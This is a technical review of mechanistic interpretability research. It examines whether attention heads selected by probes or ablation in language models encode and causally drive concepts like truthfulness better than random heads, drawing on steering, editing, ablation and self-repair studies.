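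*HalluTracer* also reports that the index of the best head changes between neighbouring layers at least 96% of the time. This is weak evidence of redundancy because the indices are arbitrary, so head 5 in one layer has no special connection to head 5 in the next. Even if each layer had one specialised head, its index would change about 97% of the time.

The heads may share something other than truthfulness. A classifier that uses only the length of the statement reaches an AUROC of 55.5% on HaluEval2 and less on the other two datasets, so length explains little. Other surface features could still contribute, a problem that control tasks for probes address. The team also never changed or removed a head in the running model, so the agreement between the fitted probes' predictions is not evidence that the heads perform the same function or that the model uses the label from any of them.

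### How averaging over layers shrinks the gap

The small excess is for a prediction averaged over about 30 layers, and single heads differ much more. Within a layer, the standard deviation of the heads' AUROC is 4.7% to 7.3% of the mean. *HalluTracer* calls this near-constant, but the mean includes the 50% that guessing would score, which makes the variation look smaller. If the average head in Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.5%, the standard deviation would be 4.4 points, a fifth of the average head's advantage over chance. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 32 heads would typically be two standard deviations, or about 9 points, above the average.

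A short calculation shows how such a gap can nearly disappear. Suppose a probe's average score is higher for true statements than for false ones by *g*. Around each average, the score varies for two reasons. One part of the variance, *A*, comes from the statement and affects every layer equally. The other part, *B*, is specific to the head and independent between layers. Averaging over *m* layers leaves *A* alone and divides *B* by *m*. With normally distributed scores, the AUROC is

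$$\Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2\,(A + B/m)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 2 appears because AUROC compares two statements, each with its own variation.

Let *g* be 1 and *A* be 0.5 for all heads. Let *B* be 0.9 for random heads and 0.3 for selected heads, which are less noisy. These illustrative values were chosen to make the final scores resemble those of Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval2.

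| Layers averaged | Random heads (%) | Selected heads (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5 | 78.5 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 83.5 | 83.9 | 0.4 |

The selected heads have the same advantage over the random heads in the last row as in the first. They are better because they are less noisy, but averaging removes most of that noise from both sets.

The gap would remain after averaging if the selected heads had a stronger signal rather than less noise. Raising their *g* to 1.32 and leaving their noise at 0.9 gives the same 78.5% for a single head, but 90.1% after averaging over 32 layers, an excess of 6.6 points. The small excess in the real data therefore suggests that the better heads mostly have less noise of their own, not that all heads are equally good. To tell these two explanations apart, a study needs to report the held-out scores of single heads as well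 as the combined score.

For someone who only wants a good detector, averaging over layers matters more than choosing heads. In *HalluTracer*, a baseline that uses the single best head in the model reaches 82.2% on HaluEval2 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 83.3% for averaged random heads. The averaged random heads score higher in all nine comparisons, although the margins of 0.1 to 0.2 points on TrueFalse are too small to mean much.

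Averaging several heads within a layer helps less, because their errors are correlated. If the noise in each pair of heads correlates at 0.74, averaging five heads improves the signal-to-noise ratio by only 12%. In the full method, which already averages over layers, using the top five heads per layer instead of the top one gained at most 0.1 points.

### Cases where few heads decode well

The best heads far outscore typical ones when researchers score heads by where they attend instead of by how well they decode a concept. *ATTNPO* ranks heads by their attention to essential reasoning steps, and the best head scores 95% in a 1.5B model and 96% in a 7B model, about 45 points above a typical head.

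Much of the difference comes from the measurement. *ATTNPO* measures the attention each head gives to a step instead of fitting a probe to the head's output, so a head scores well only if its own attention pattern favours essential steps. A probe on the head's output uses 128 numbers and can pick up information that the head merely copied from the residual stream. The same model could therefore have a few heads that attend to essential steps and hundreds whose outputs reveal which steps are essential.

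However, attention scores don't always single out a few heads. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) trained a classifier on one number per head, an attention ratio meant to show whether the model is using the context it was given. About 5% to 10% of heads reached an accuracy above 80% and most did poorly, except in Mistral, where the vast majority did well on their own. The excess can evidently depend on the model even when the measurement stays the same.

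*Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (2025) probes head outputs in a model that processes images and text. The best head had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.537, the 49th-best had 0.504, and the best full layer had 0.533. Scores differ little among the top heads, but without the scores of ordinary heads we can't tell whether random ones would have done nearly as well.

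In the original ITI experiment on TruthfulQA, many heads were near chance, so random heads would probably have scored much lower than the selected ones. *HalluTracer* did not include TruthfulQA in its head-selection test. Its main results on that benchmark aren't comparable with ITI's either, because it probes the heads before the model has written any of the answer, whereas ITI probed them with the whole answer in the context. A small decoding excess on HaluEval2, TrueFalse and HELM therefore doesn't rule out that the 48 heads chosen by ITI were better than others at decoding truth.

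## Steering selected heads and steering random heads

Li and colleagues showed that shifting their selected heads made a model more truthful, but they did not show that shifting random heads would have done worse. Wang and Veitch compared the two on Alpaca-7B. They repeated ITI with 16 selected heads out of 1,024, then drew 16 random sets of 16 heads. For each random set, they computed steering directions in the usual way and shifted the heads at a range of strengths.

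Steering the selected heads produced much higher scores than steering random heads on ITI's combined measure of truth and informativeness (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The paper doesn't name the test behind the p-value. A rank test with 16 random sets could not give a p-value below 1/17, or 0.059, so the reported value must depend on further assumptions about how the scores vary.

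### Noisy directions for weak heads

ITI uses the same activations to rank the heads and to compute each head's direction. Wang and Veitch point out that this could explain the gap between selected and random heads. If a head's outputs hardly differ between true and false answers, the measured difference between their averages is mostly sampling noise, and the head gets a poor direction. Random heads then have two disadvantages, their location and their direction, and the comparison can't separate them.

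A rough calculation shows which heads this affects. Suppose a head's 128 outputs each vary with a standard deviation of 1 around their averages, and the averages for true and false answers are a distance δ apart. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of Φ(δ/2), with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. With *n* examples of each kind, the cosine between the measured direction and the real one is roughly

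$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 128 \cdot 2/n}}$$

A cosine of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. With 1,750 examples of each kind, about what 60% of TruthfulQA's answers would provide, the values are:

| Probe accuracy | δ | Cosine with the real direction |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1.91 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 52% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

ITI scales each shift to the head's own standard deviation, so a head with 52% probe accuracy gets a full-sized shift in a mostly random direction. This is close to the random-direction control in the ITI paper, which barely changed the model's answers. A head with 60% accuracy still gets a fairly good direction, so noise is a strong explanation only if many of the random heads were near chance. The calculation is also optimistic, because answers to the same question resemble each other and so give less information than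 independent examples.

### Training an edit for each set of heads

To remove this disadvantage, Wang and Veitch trained a new edit for each set of heads instead of computing it from averages. They arranged the data as 6,560 pairs, each with a question $x$, a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$. They then used IPO, a method for training models on preferred and dispreferred answers, which minimises

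$$\sum_i \left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+|x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-|x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability under the original model and $\pi_\phi$ the probability under the edited one. The two logarithms measure how far the edit has shifted the model towards the true answer and away from the false one, and training pushes this shift towards a target of 1/(2τ). With τ at 0.1, the smallest value tested, the target is 5, so the odds of the true answer against the false one should rise about 150-fold. The loss penalises overshooting as much as falling short, which discourages changing the model more than necessary.

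The edit itself is a rank-1 LoRA update, which adds the product of one column and one row of trained numbers to a weight matrix. Wang and Veitch applied it to each layer's output projection and rewrote it so that they could confine it to a chosen set of heads *A*:

$$r^{l+1}_{\text{edited}} = r^{l+1} + \langle a^l, o^l\rangle \sum_{h \in A} W_h^l\, b_h^l$$

The vector $b_h$ has 128 numbers and has the same role as ITI's direction for head *h*. The vector $a$ has 4,096 numbers. Its product with $o^l$, the stacked outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, sets the steering strength, which can therefore vary between tokens.

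They first trained this edit with every head in the model available. It performed far better than ITI and balanced truth and informativeness nearly perfectly. The training changed only the output projections, although the paper describes it as fine-tuning the entire model. The result is therefore the upper limit for this kind of edit, not for retraining all the weights.

The edit did about as well with only the 16 selected heads available as with all heads available. But it often did just as well with 16 random heads, including those that had looked useless under ITI's shift. This weakens what would have been, under the old standard, excellent evidence that truthfulness resides in the selected heads. Wang and Veitch plot these scores but don't tabulate them, so we can't put a number on the excess. They did, however, find no advantage for the selected heads in the answers the model wrote.

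The selected heads still had a small advantage in multiple-choice accuracy, though a smaller one than with ITI's shift. A model can rank a true answer above a false one without being likely to write either. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes. They caution that their results aren't rigorous evidence even for that.

### One head at a time

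Sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch sampled 24 single heads at random and trained the edit on each one. Five of the 24 matched the edit that used every head, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 24 runs from 7% to 42%, so between 70 and 430 of the model's heads might each be sufficient alone, which is too many for any one of them to be the only location of truthfulness.

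This result is only weak evidence that probe accuracy doesn't help. A random sample of 24 heads would contain, on average, only one of the 48 with the best probes, so five successes without a high probe score would be unsurprising even if probe accuracy helped. The result does show that steering a head can work without a good probe.

Editing any one of the other 19 heads fell short of the full edit, so location matters when only one head is edited. Selecting heads by probe could have produced an excess over random heads here, but the paper doesn't report the results of editing the best-probed heads one at a time.

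### Judging a location by its best edit

Wang and Veitch argue that researchers should judge a location by the best edit they can make there. A weak edit gives only a lower limit on what a location can do. If one set of heads gets a good edit and another gets a poor one, the difference in scores may come entirely from the edits.

Li and colleagues found that ITI worked less well when it shifted all 1,024 heads than when it shifted only 48. Any edit to 48 heads is also an edit to all 1,024 in which the other 976 shifts are zero, so the best edit to all heads must be at least as good as the best edit to 48. Their shift to all heads was therefore not the best one available, and the comparison can't show that the extra heads are useless or harmful for truthfulness. With the trained edit, using all the heads no longer made the result worse.

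A strong enough optimiser can make almost any location work, so an excess near zero may reflect the edit more than the heads. Suppose that each unit of push raises truthfulness by 2 points through a selected head and by 1 point through a random head, up to a ceiling of 20 points. A push of 5 gives gains of 10 and 5 points, an excess of 5. A push of 20 gives a gain of 20 points through either head, so the excess is zero even though the selected head is twice as responsive below the ceiling.

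Sixteen random heads typically fall in about 13 different layers, so Wang and Veitch's edit has about 55,000 trainable numbers, while ITI's vectors for the same heads have 2,048. Most of the 55,000 belong to $a$, which isn't restricted to the chosen heads, so an edit that writes through one random head can still read from all 32 heads in its layer, including any with good probes. Wang and Veitch note that a constant strength could replace $a$, which would make the test of location stricter.

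Writing an edit through an arbitrary head isn't much of a handicap either. One head's block of the output projection can add vectors from a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. If that subspace were randomly oriented, it would contain a vector with a cosine of about $\sqrt{128/4096}$, or 0.18, with any target direction. The overlap is small, but training can compensate by increasing the edit's strength. The head may then serve only as an entry point to the stream, and its ordinary function may not matter.

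The objection supports Wang and Veitch's main point. If training can make an edit succeed almost anywhere, a successful edit is very weak evidence that the behaviour is located in the edited heads. But they also write that localisation "clearly fails" in their example and that truthfulness does not appear to be localisable. The data don't support these stronger claims, because both sets of heads reach the maximum score and so can't be ranked by it. Repeating the comparison with fewer heads, a constant edit strength and a limit on how far the model's predictions may move would show whether random heads need a larger edit to reach the same score.

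### Where facts are stored and where edits work

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* had already found a similar mismatch, in MLP layers rather than attention heads. It used causal tracing to locate 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. For a fact such as the country Paris is in, the study added noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which made the right answer unlikely. It then copied MLP outputs from a clean run into five neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

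The study then edited the same facts with ROME, a method that makes a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing finds the best place to edit, a fact should be easier to overwrite at a layer where its tracing effect is large. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

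A ceiling effect may again be part of the explanation. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. However, the study repeated the analysis with other methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left tracing much more to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest link between tracing and editing success came from an artificial task that closely resembles tracing, in which the edit has to produce the right answer despite the noise.

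The paper suggests that an edit at one layer can override what a fact's usual layers contribute. If so, tracing is a good guide to where the model carries a fact but a poor guide to where to edit it. The same may be true of using probes to choose which heads to steer, though the study didn't test probes or heads.

### A trained edit with less freedom

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, trained a simpler edit and found that the choice of heads still made some difference. They learned one fixed vector for each chosen head and added it to the head's output at every token. Unlike Wang and Veitch's edit, this one uses no information from other heads. They edited about 3% of the heads in three models, on TruthfulQA and two reasoning tasks. The reasoning tasks are MQuAKE, where the model reasons from an altered fact, and CLUTRR, where it works out family relationships. The table gives percent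 accuracy, with TruthfulQA as multiple choice.

| Model and task | No edit | Random heads | Probe-selected heads | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, TruthfulQA | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-7B, MQuAKE | 23.3 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-7B, CLUTRR | 60.2 | 86.0 | 84.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama 2-7B, TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2-7B, MQuAKE | 18.9 | 71.9 | 73.8 | 1.9 |
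| Llama 2-7B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 88.0 | 86.7 | −1.3 |
| Llama 2-13B, TruthfulQA | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2-13B, MQuAKE | 25.4 | 67.1 | 74.6 | 7.5 |
| Llama 2-13B, CLUTRR | 64.7 | 90.7 | 87.6 | −3.1 |

Steering random heads gives an average score of 69.4%, compared with 71.9% for probe-selected heads. Since the models score about 38% without an edit, steering random heads gives more than 90% of the improvement that steering probe-selected heads does. On CLUTRR, random heads beat probe-selected heads in all three models. Yin and colleagues also trained a scaling factor on every head and selected the heads with the largest factors. These heads averaged 73.4%, 1.5 points above the probe-selected heads.

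On TruthfulQA, using heads selected by their scaling factors for a different task lowered performance by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B some of these heads did worse than random ones. This suggests that the choice of heads matters and that the right choice depends on the task, at least for this edit.

These results needn't contradict Wang and Veitch's. The TruthfulQA scores are for multiple choice, where Wang and Veitch also saw a small advantage for selected heads. Yin and colleagues also tested written answers, but only with heads chosen by their own method.

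The random heads came from the whole model. Yin and colleagues also tried two other ways of choosing them, taking the same number from each layer or favouring important layers. Both did worse, so the table shows their strongest random baseline. They don't report how much the score varies between random sets. The 10.5-point excess for Llama 2-7B could partly reflect an unlucky draw, since random heads did about 8 points better on TruthfulQA in the other two models.

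Differences between draws can be far larger than that. *Inherited Heads* steered five layer-matched random sets of 29 heads in Ultravox, an audio language model, and accuracy ranged from 0.8% to 65% across the sets. In Qwen2-Audio, the range across five sets of 34 heads was only 13.3% to 15.8%. Kadir and Sonntag used 20 or more draws per selection and found no selection that steered better than its random sets.

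### Heads chosen by their effect on the output

Two further studies found that selected heads beat random ones by a clear margin, but neither used probes to select them. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) wanted models to work through maths problems even when the prompt asked for a direct answer. For each head, they computed the direction from its average output on questions the model got wrong to its average output on questions it got right. Most heads show some such difference, so the researchers needed another way to choose which heads to use.

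They looked at how the model's answers began. Correct answers often started with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. They scored each head by how far its shift would favour the openings of correct answers if it went straight to the output:

$$s_h = \left\langle W_U^{\top}\,(p_+ - p_-),\; W_h\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h \right\rangle$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final residual stream into token scores, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the frequencies of first tokens in correct and wrong answers. They steered the eight highest-scoring heads in a band of late layers.

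On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8% without steering and 45.0% with the selected heads steered. Steering eight random heads from the same layers, along their own directions and at the same strength, gave 41.1%, a gain of only 0.3 points. The excess over random heads is therefore 3.9 points, or about 20 problems. Steering the selected heads in random directions gave 39.7%.

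That is good evidence that the choice of heads matters here, but the test is small. The paper doesn't state how many random sets it used, and the standard error of one accuracy on 500 problems is 2.2 points, although comparing methods on the same problems is more precise than that figure suggests. The main results table has slightly different figures for the same model and benchmark, 42.4% without steering and 45.2% with it. This gain of 2.8 points is the smallest among the nine combinations of model and benchmark. A random control would have been more informative for the combination with the largest gain, 38.6 points.

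The comparison also used the same strength setting for both sets of heads but did not match the total size of their shifts. A head gets a high score if its shift is both large and well aimed, so the selected heads probably moved the residual stream further than the random ones. When comparing bands of layers, Dutta and colleagues matched the total length of the shifts. Doing the same for random heads would show how much of the 3.9 points comes from size alone.

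Steering the eight heads with the best probes lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations, and took Llama on MATH-500 from 42.4% to 23.6%. This is far below the 41.1% for random heads, but the random heads all came from late layers, and the other settings were not matched either. The search for the best strength also started at 8, and weaker shifts would presumably have done less damage. Still, the heads whose probes best predicted correctness were clearly not a safe choice for steering.

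*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reports a much larger excess. It tests whether a model follows the system prompt when the user's message contradicts it, for example by asking for French when the system prompt demands English. For each prompt, the method selects heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the predicted first token than the system's does. In those heads, it multiplies the information from the system's instruction by 3.5 and from the user's by 0.25. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system prompt, with simple and detailed instructions and two prompt templates.

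| Heads edited | Simple, first template | Simple, second | Detailed, first | Detailed, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| Selected | 83.5 | 85.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Random half of all heads | 58.6 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 58.8 |
| All heads not selected | 5.4 | 6.6 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| All heads | 83.9 | 86.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |

Editing the selected heads beats editing a random half of all heads by 16 to 25 points, though the random half still achieves about 72% of the selected heads' average gain. A random half contains about half of the selected heads, and these evidently produce most of its gain, because editing only the unselected heads barely improves on no edit at all. The 72% figure therefore makes the choice of heads look less important than it is.

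Neither control necessarily has the same number of heads as the selection, and the selection could be large. In this model, each group of four attention heads shares the stored vectors that the method edits, and the method edits them if any of the four heads qualifies. If each head independently had a one-in-five chance of qualifying, the method would edit the vectors of 59% of the groups.

Editing every head worked slightly better than editing only the selected ones, so selection didn't improve obedience. It did reduce the share of answers that collapsed into repetition, which was 0.02% with the selected heads, 0.29% with all heads and 0.35% with the random half.

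## Why a head that encodes a concept may add little to the output

Steering results can hide a real advantage of the selected heads, but those heads may also contribute little to the output, even when a probe reads the concept from them without error. Later layers may not use the information, or other heads may also supply it. Later parts of the model may compensate when a head is removed, or the head may mainly serve other tasks.

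### Information that later layers don't read

A probe and the rest of the model use a head's output in different ways. The probe computes $w \cdot o_h$, with weights $w$ fitted to predict the label. Suppose that the model's answer depends on one direction $u$ in the residual stream. The head then adds

$$u^{\top} W_h\, o_h$$

to the answer's score, where $W_h$ is its block of the output projection. Nothing in the fitting of the probe makes $w$ resemble $W_h^{\top}u$, the direction that affects the answer.

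Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first, *t*, is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second, *s*, is +1 for long statements and −1 for short ones. If $W_h^{\top}u$ is (0, 2), the head adds 0 × *t* + 2 × *s* to the score. A probe with weights (1, 0) classifies every statement correctly as true or false, but setting *t* to zero or steering it to 10 doesn't change the score.

Ablating the whole head would still change the score, because it also removes 2*s*. A researcher could easily mistake this change for evidence that the model uses the truth signal.

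Models do seem to leave unused some of the information that a truth probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model followed an instruction to judge factual statements incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the residual stream as a sum of a few of 16,384 learned directions, called features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

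Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13% of statements with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features mostly changed the probe's own reading, but they also had some effect on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller. Removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

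### Depth and distance in bracket sequences

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, looked for unused information in transformers small enough to check directly, with two layers and one head per layer. In a sequence such as ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the most recent unclosed opening bracket. When the two brackets of a pair are at least ten positions apart, the main models get the closing one right at least 98.2% of the time. To do so, the second layer's head puts about 98% or more of its attention on the matching opening bracket.

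The model's task requires identifying which bracket to close, but not counting exactly how many are open. A linear probe could still predict that number, the depth, with a correlation of 0.67, and another probe predicted how far apart two brackets are in the nested structure with a correlation of 0.35. Sharma and colleagues removed the dimensions that the distance probe uses from the model's 64-dimensional residual stream, and compared the damage with that from removing random dimensions.

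| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance dimensions | Accuracy lost, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

With eight dimensions removed, the excess over random was −0.47. Removing the depth directions also had no effect in models trained on harder versions of the task. In those models, blocking the second head's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random position.

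The evidence on distance is weaker than it looks in the table. The probe's predictions were slightly worse than always guessing the average distance, so the correlation shows only that the probe ranked distances better than chance.

The location of the test also matters. The probes read the output of the final block, after both heads have finished. If the removal happened there too, as the description suggests, it could affect the answer only through the last matrix, which turns the stream into token scores. The model could have used the same information earlier, and a test in an appendix suggests that it did. Sharma and colleagues removed eight corresponding dimensions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends, and attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78. They conclude that the directions help to guide attention. However, they report no random comparison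 for this test, and removing eight random dimensions from the stream had done a lot of damage.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) objects to a common test of whether a model needs some information, deleting the direction a probe found. Suppose a model stores the label *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a newly fitted probe reads the label from the second copy without error. The model fails if later layers use the first copy, but its output stays the same if they use the second. The label can still be read in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

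Jiang checked this in small models of several types, trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs.

A stricter test deletes one direction after another and fits a new probe each time. Jiang continued until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. On the bit-string task and a task about combining permutations, deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the full set removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%, so the near-zero effects of single directions had been misleading.

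These models had to output the same quantity that the probes were reading, so we should expect a large effect. The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues never had to output depth, so their result and Jiang's can both be right. Without a refitted probe, though, we can't tell whether the bracket models still encoded depth.

One run in Jiang's study is better evidence of unused information. After 23 directions were deleted from a Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer), a new probe scored 51.4%, where chance was 50%, yet the model still solved the bit-string task with no loss. However, other runs of the same design lost much more, and the information may have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read.

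The objection also applies to heads, because ablating a head removes all of its 128 numbers but not what earlier layers have already written to the residual stream. A researcher can check whether the concept is still there by fitting a new probe to the stream after the ablation. If that probe still works, the ablation tested whether the model needs those heads, not whether it needs the concept.

### Heads that can replace each other

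Suppose the output is min(1, *a* + *b*), where heads A and B supply *a* and *b*, and both normally equal 1.

| Heads left in place | *a* + *b* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When two heads are redundant, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both eliminates the concept's effect on the output. A researcher who averages the effects of single ablations would give the pair a score of 0, even though that effect depends on it completely.

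Ablating all the selected heads together helps only if the selection includes every copy. If ten heads each supply 1 and a researcher ablates five of them, the other five keep the output at 1. The selected heads show no excess over random heads, even though they contribute the same thing as the five that remain. Ablating larger sets would eventually reveal this redundancy, but large ablations also damage the model in general, so they need to be compared with ablations of random sets of the same size.

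Steering can give a different result from ablation, and whether the head appears to matter depends on the direction of steering. Changing A's contribution from 1 to −1 lowers both the sum and the output to 0, although deleting A had no effect. Raising A's contribution from 1 to 5 doesn't change the output because it is already at its ceiling.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues found real redundancy. They trained four models to make a verb agree with its subject. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, blocking the second layer was not enough, because the first layer's head also carried information about the subject. Blocking both layers made accuracy collapse. Testing only the second layer of that model would have made attention to the subject look less important than it was. Redundancy can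 also be partial, as with the four heads in Xu's codeword model.

### Later components that compensate

In the toy example, B supplies 1 whether or not A is present, but in self-repair, a later component changes its output when an earlier one is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might teach it to cope with missing parts. The paper also found that late MLP layers push down the score of the token the model currently favours. If an ablation makes that token less likely, those layers may push it down less, which would hide part of the ablation's effect.

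*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this for single heads. A head's direct effect is what it adds to a token's score without passing through later layers. If nothing compensates, ablating the head should lower the score by about that amount, so

$$\text{self-repair} \approx \text{direct effect} - \text{fall in score after ablation}$$

For example, if a head directly adds 1.0 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3, later components have made up the other 0.7. The study ablated heads in Pythia-1B and other models by replacing their outputs with outputs from different text, and found this self-repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was imperfect, leaving a small but noticeable fall in score.

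Self-repair can shrink an excess considerably. Suppose the selected heads have an average direct effect of 1.0 and random heads 0.1, and later components compensate for 70% of every loss. The excess then falls from 0.9 to 0.27. A head whose ablation has a small effect may therefore still have a large direct effect in the intact model.

Compensation can come from heads that stop lowering the right answer's score, as well as from spare copies. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies GPT-2 small on sentences in which the model has to pick the right one of two names. Three "name mover" heads copy that name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, two later heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. These two normally lower the score of the name that the name movers copy.

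*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps compensation out of the measurement by holding the outputs of later attention layers at their original values while replacing the output of one head. This measures what the head contributes when later heads can't react. An ordinary ablation lets them react, so it measures what the running model loses. Reporting both would help a reader judge whether a small ablation effect comes from compensation.

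### Heads with a general role

A head may encode the target concept but contribute mainly to other tasks. Ablating it might then leave performance on the target task intact, or reduce performance on many tasks about equally. In the second case, its task specificity will be close to zero.

Quirke found a clear example in Mistral-7B. Ablating the five heads selected for arithmetic lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.951 nats on arithmetic and by 0.953 nats on the worst-affected other task. Ablating just one head in the first layer lowered it by 0.877 nats on arithmetic and by almost exactly as much on another task. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, however, the damage was mainly confined to the target task.

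Whether a head looks specific to one task can depend on the score. Ablating one head in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of arithmetic answers much more than that of other answers. But when Quirke measured accuracy instead, it fell by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on another task.

### Huang's test of specificity

In Huang's copying test on GPT-2 small, the five selected heads also beat layer-matched random heads:

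| Heads ablated, one at a time | Average effect on held-out copying (nats) | Middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 of 144 | 0.412 | – |
| Random sets of 5 from any layer | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random sets of 5, layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the 1,000 sets in either control scored as high as the selected heads, so p is 0.001, the lowest value possible. The layer-matched average is only slightly above the average for heads from any layer, so depth explains little of the excess. A fall of 0.412 nats would typically lower the probability of the right word from about 44% to about 29%.

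The evidence that the heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Their task specificity was 0.139 nats, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). In the larger rerun, the advantage on copying remained, but specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274).

These results don't rule out a special role in copying, because addition is a poor control task for a model that never adds correctly. The right answer typically had a probability of only 0.06%, and ablating a selected head would lower it to about 0.045% on average. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001).

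Three of the five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first layer and one is in the second. Every later layer can use their output, so it isn't surprising that ablating them affects more than one task. Huang doesn't claim that these heads perform the copying.

The selected and random scores are both averages of single-head effects, so comparing them can't detect redundancy between heads. Setting a head to zero also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which may cause part of the damage. Huang suggests checking this by replacing the head's output with its average, but did not run the check.

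A coding error can also make an important head look unimportant. The faulty code that Huang found acted after the heads' outputs were mixed, so someone using it could report that a head has no effect without having removed it. The effects it gave differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.067 nats per head, more than twice the average effect of the random sets. In DistilGPT2, the same error gave effects whose correlation with the correct ones was only 0.001.

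### Needed and readable, but not transferable

Even heads that pass both a probe test and an ablation test may not carry the concept in a form the model can reuse. Quirke tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using heads selected by ablation for tasks such as calculating times or comparing numbers. Simple classifiers identified a prompt's task from the outputs of five selected heads with 76% to 93% accuracy.

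Quirke then copied a head's activations from one prompt into a prompt for a different computation. If the head's activations cause the model to add, copying them from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model more likely to give the addition answer.

The most detailed case is Qwen2.5-7B answering questions about clock times, such as what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these questions and by at most 0.486 nats on other tasks. For the leading head, restoring the original activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring them over the answer repaired only 6%, so this head is evidently needed while the model processes the question.

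Copying that head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats. Copying them from another subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.338 nats. Scores for impossible answers also rose. So the copied activations changed the context in some general way and didn't specifically carry the instruction to add.

Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads for which restoring activations over the prompt could repair the damage caused by disrupting them, but copying the activations into another prompt never transferred a computation. One is a head that Llama needs for questions about digits. Restoring its activations repaired all of the damage, but copying them into another prompt changed the score by only 0.001 nats. In the other cases, the change was tiny, in the wrong direction, or matched by a control.

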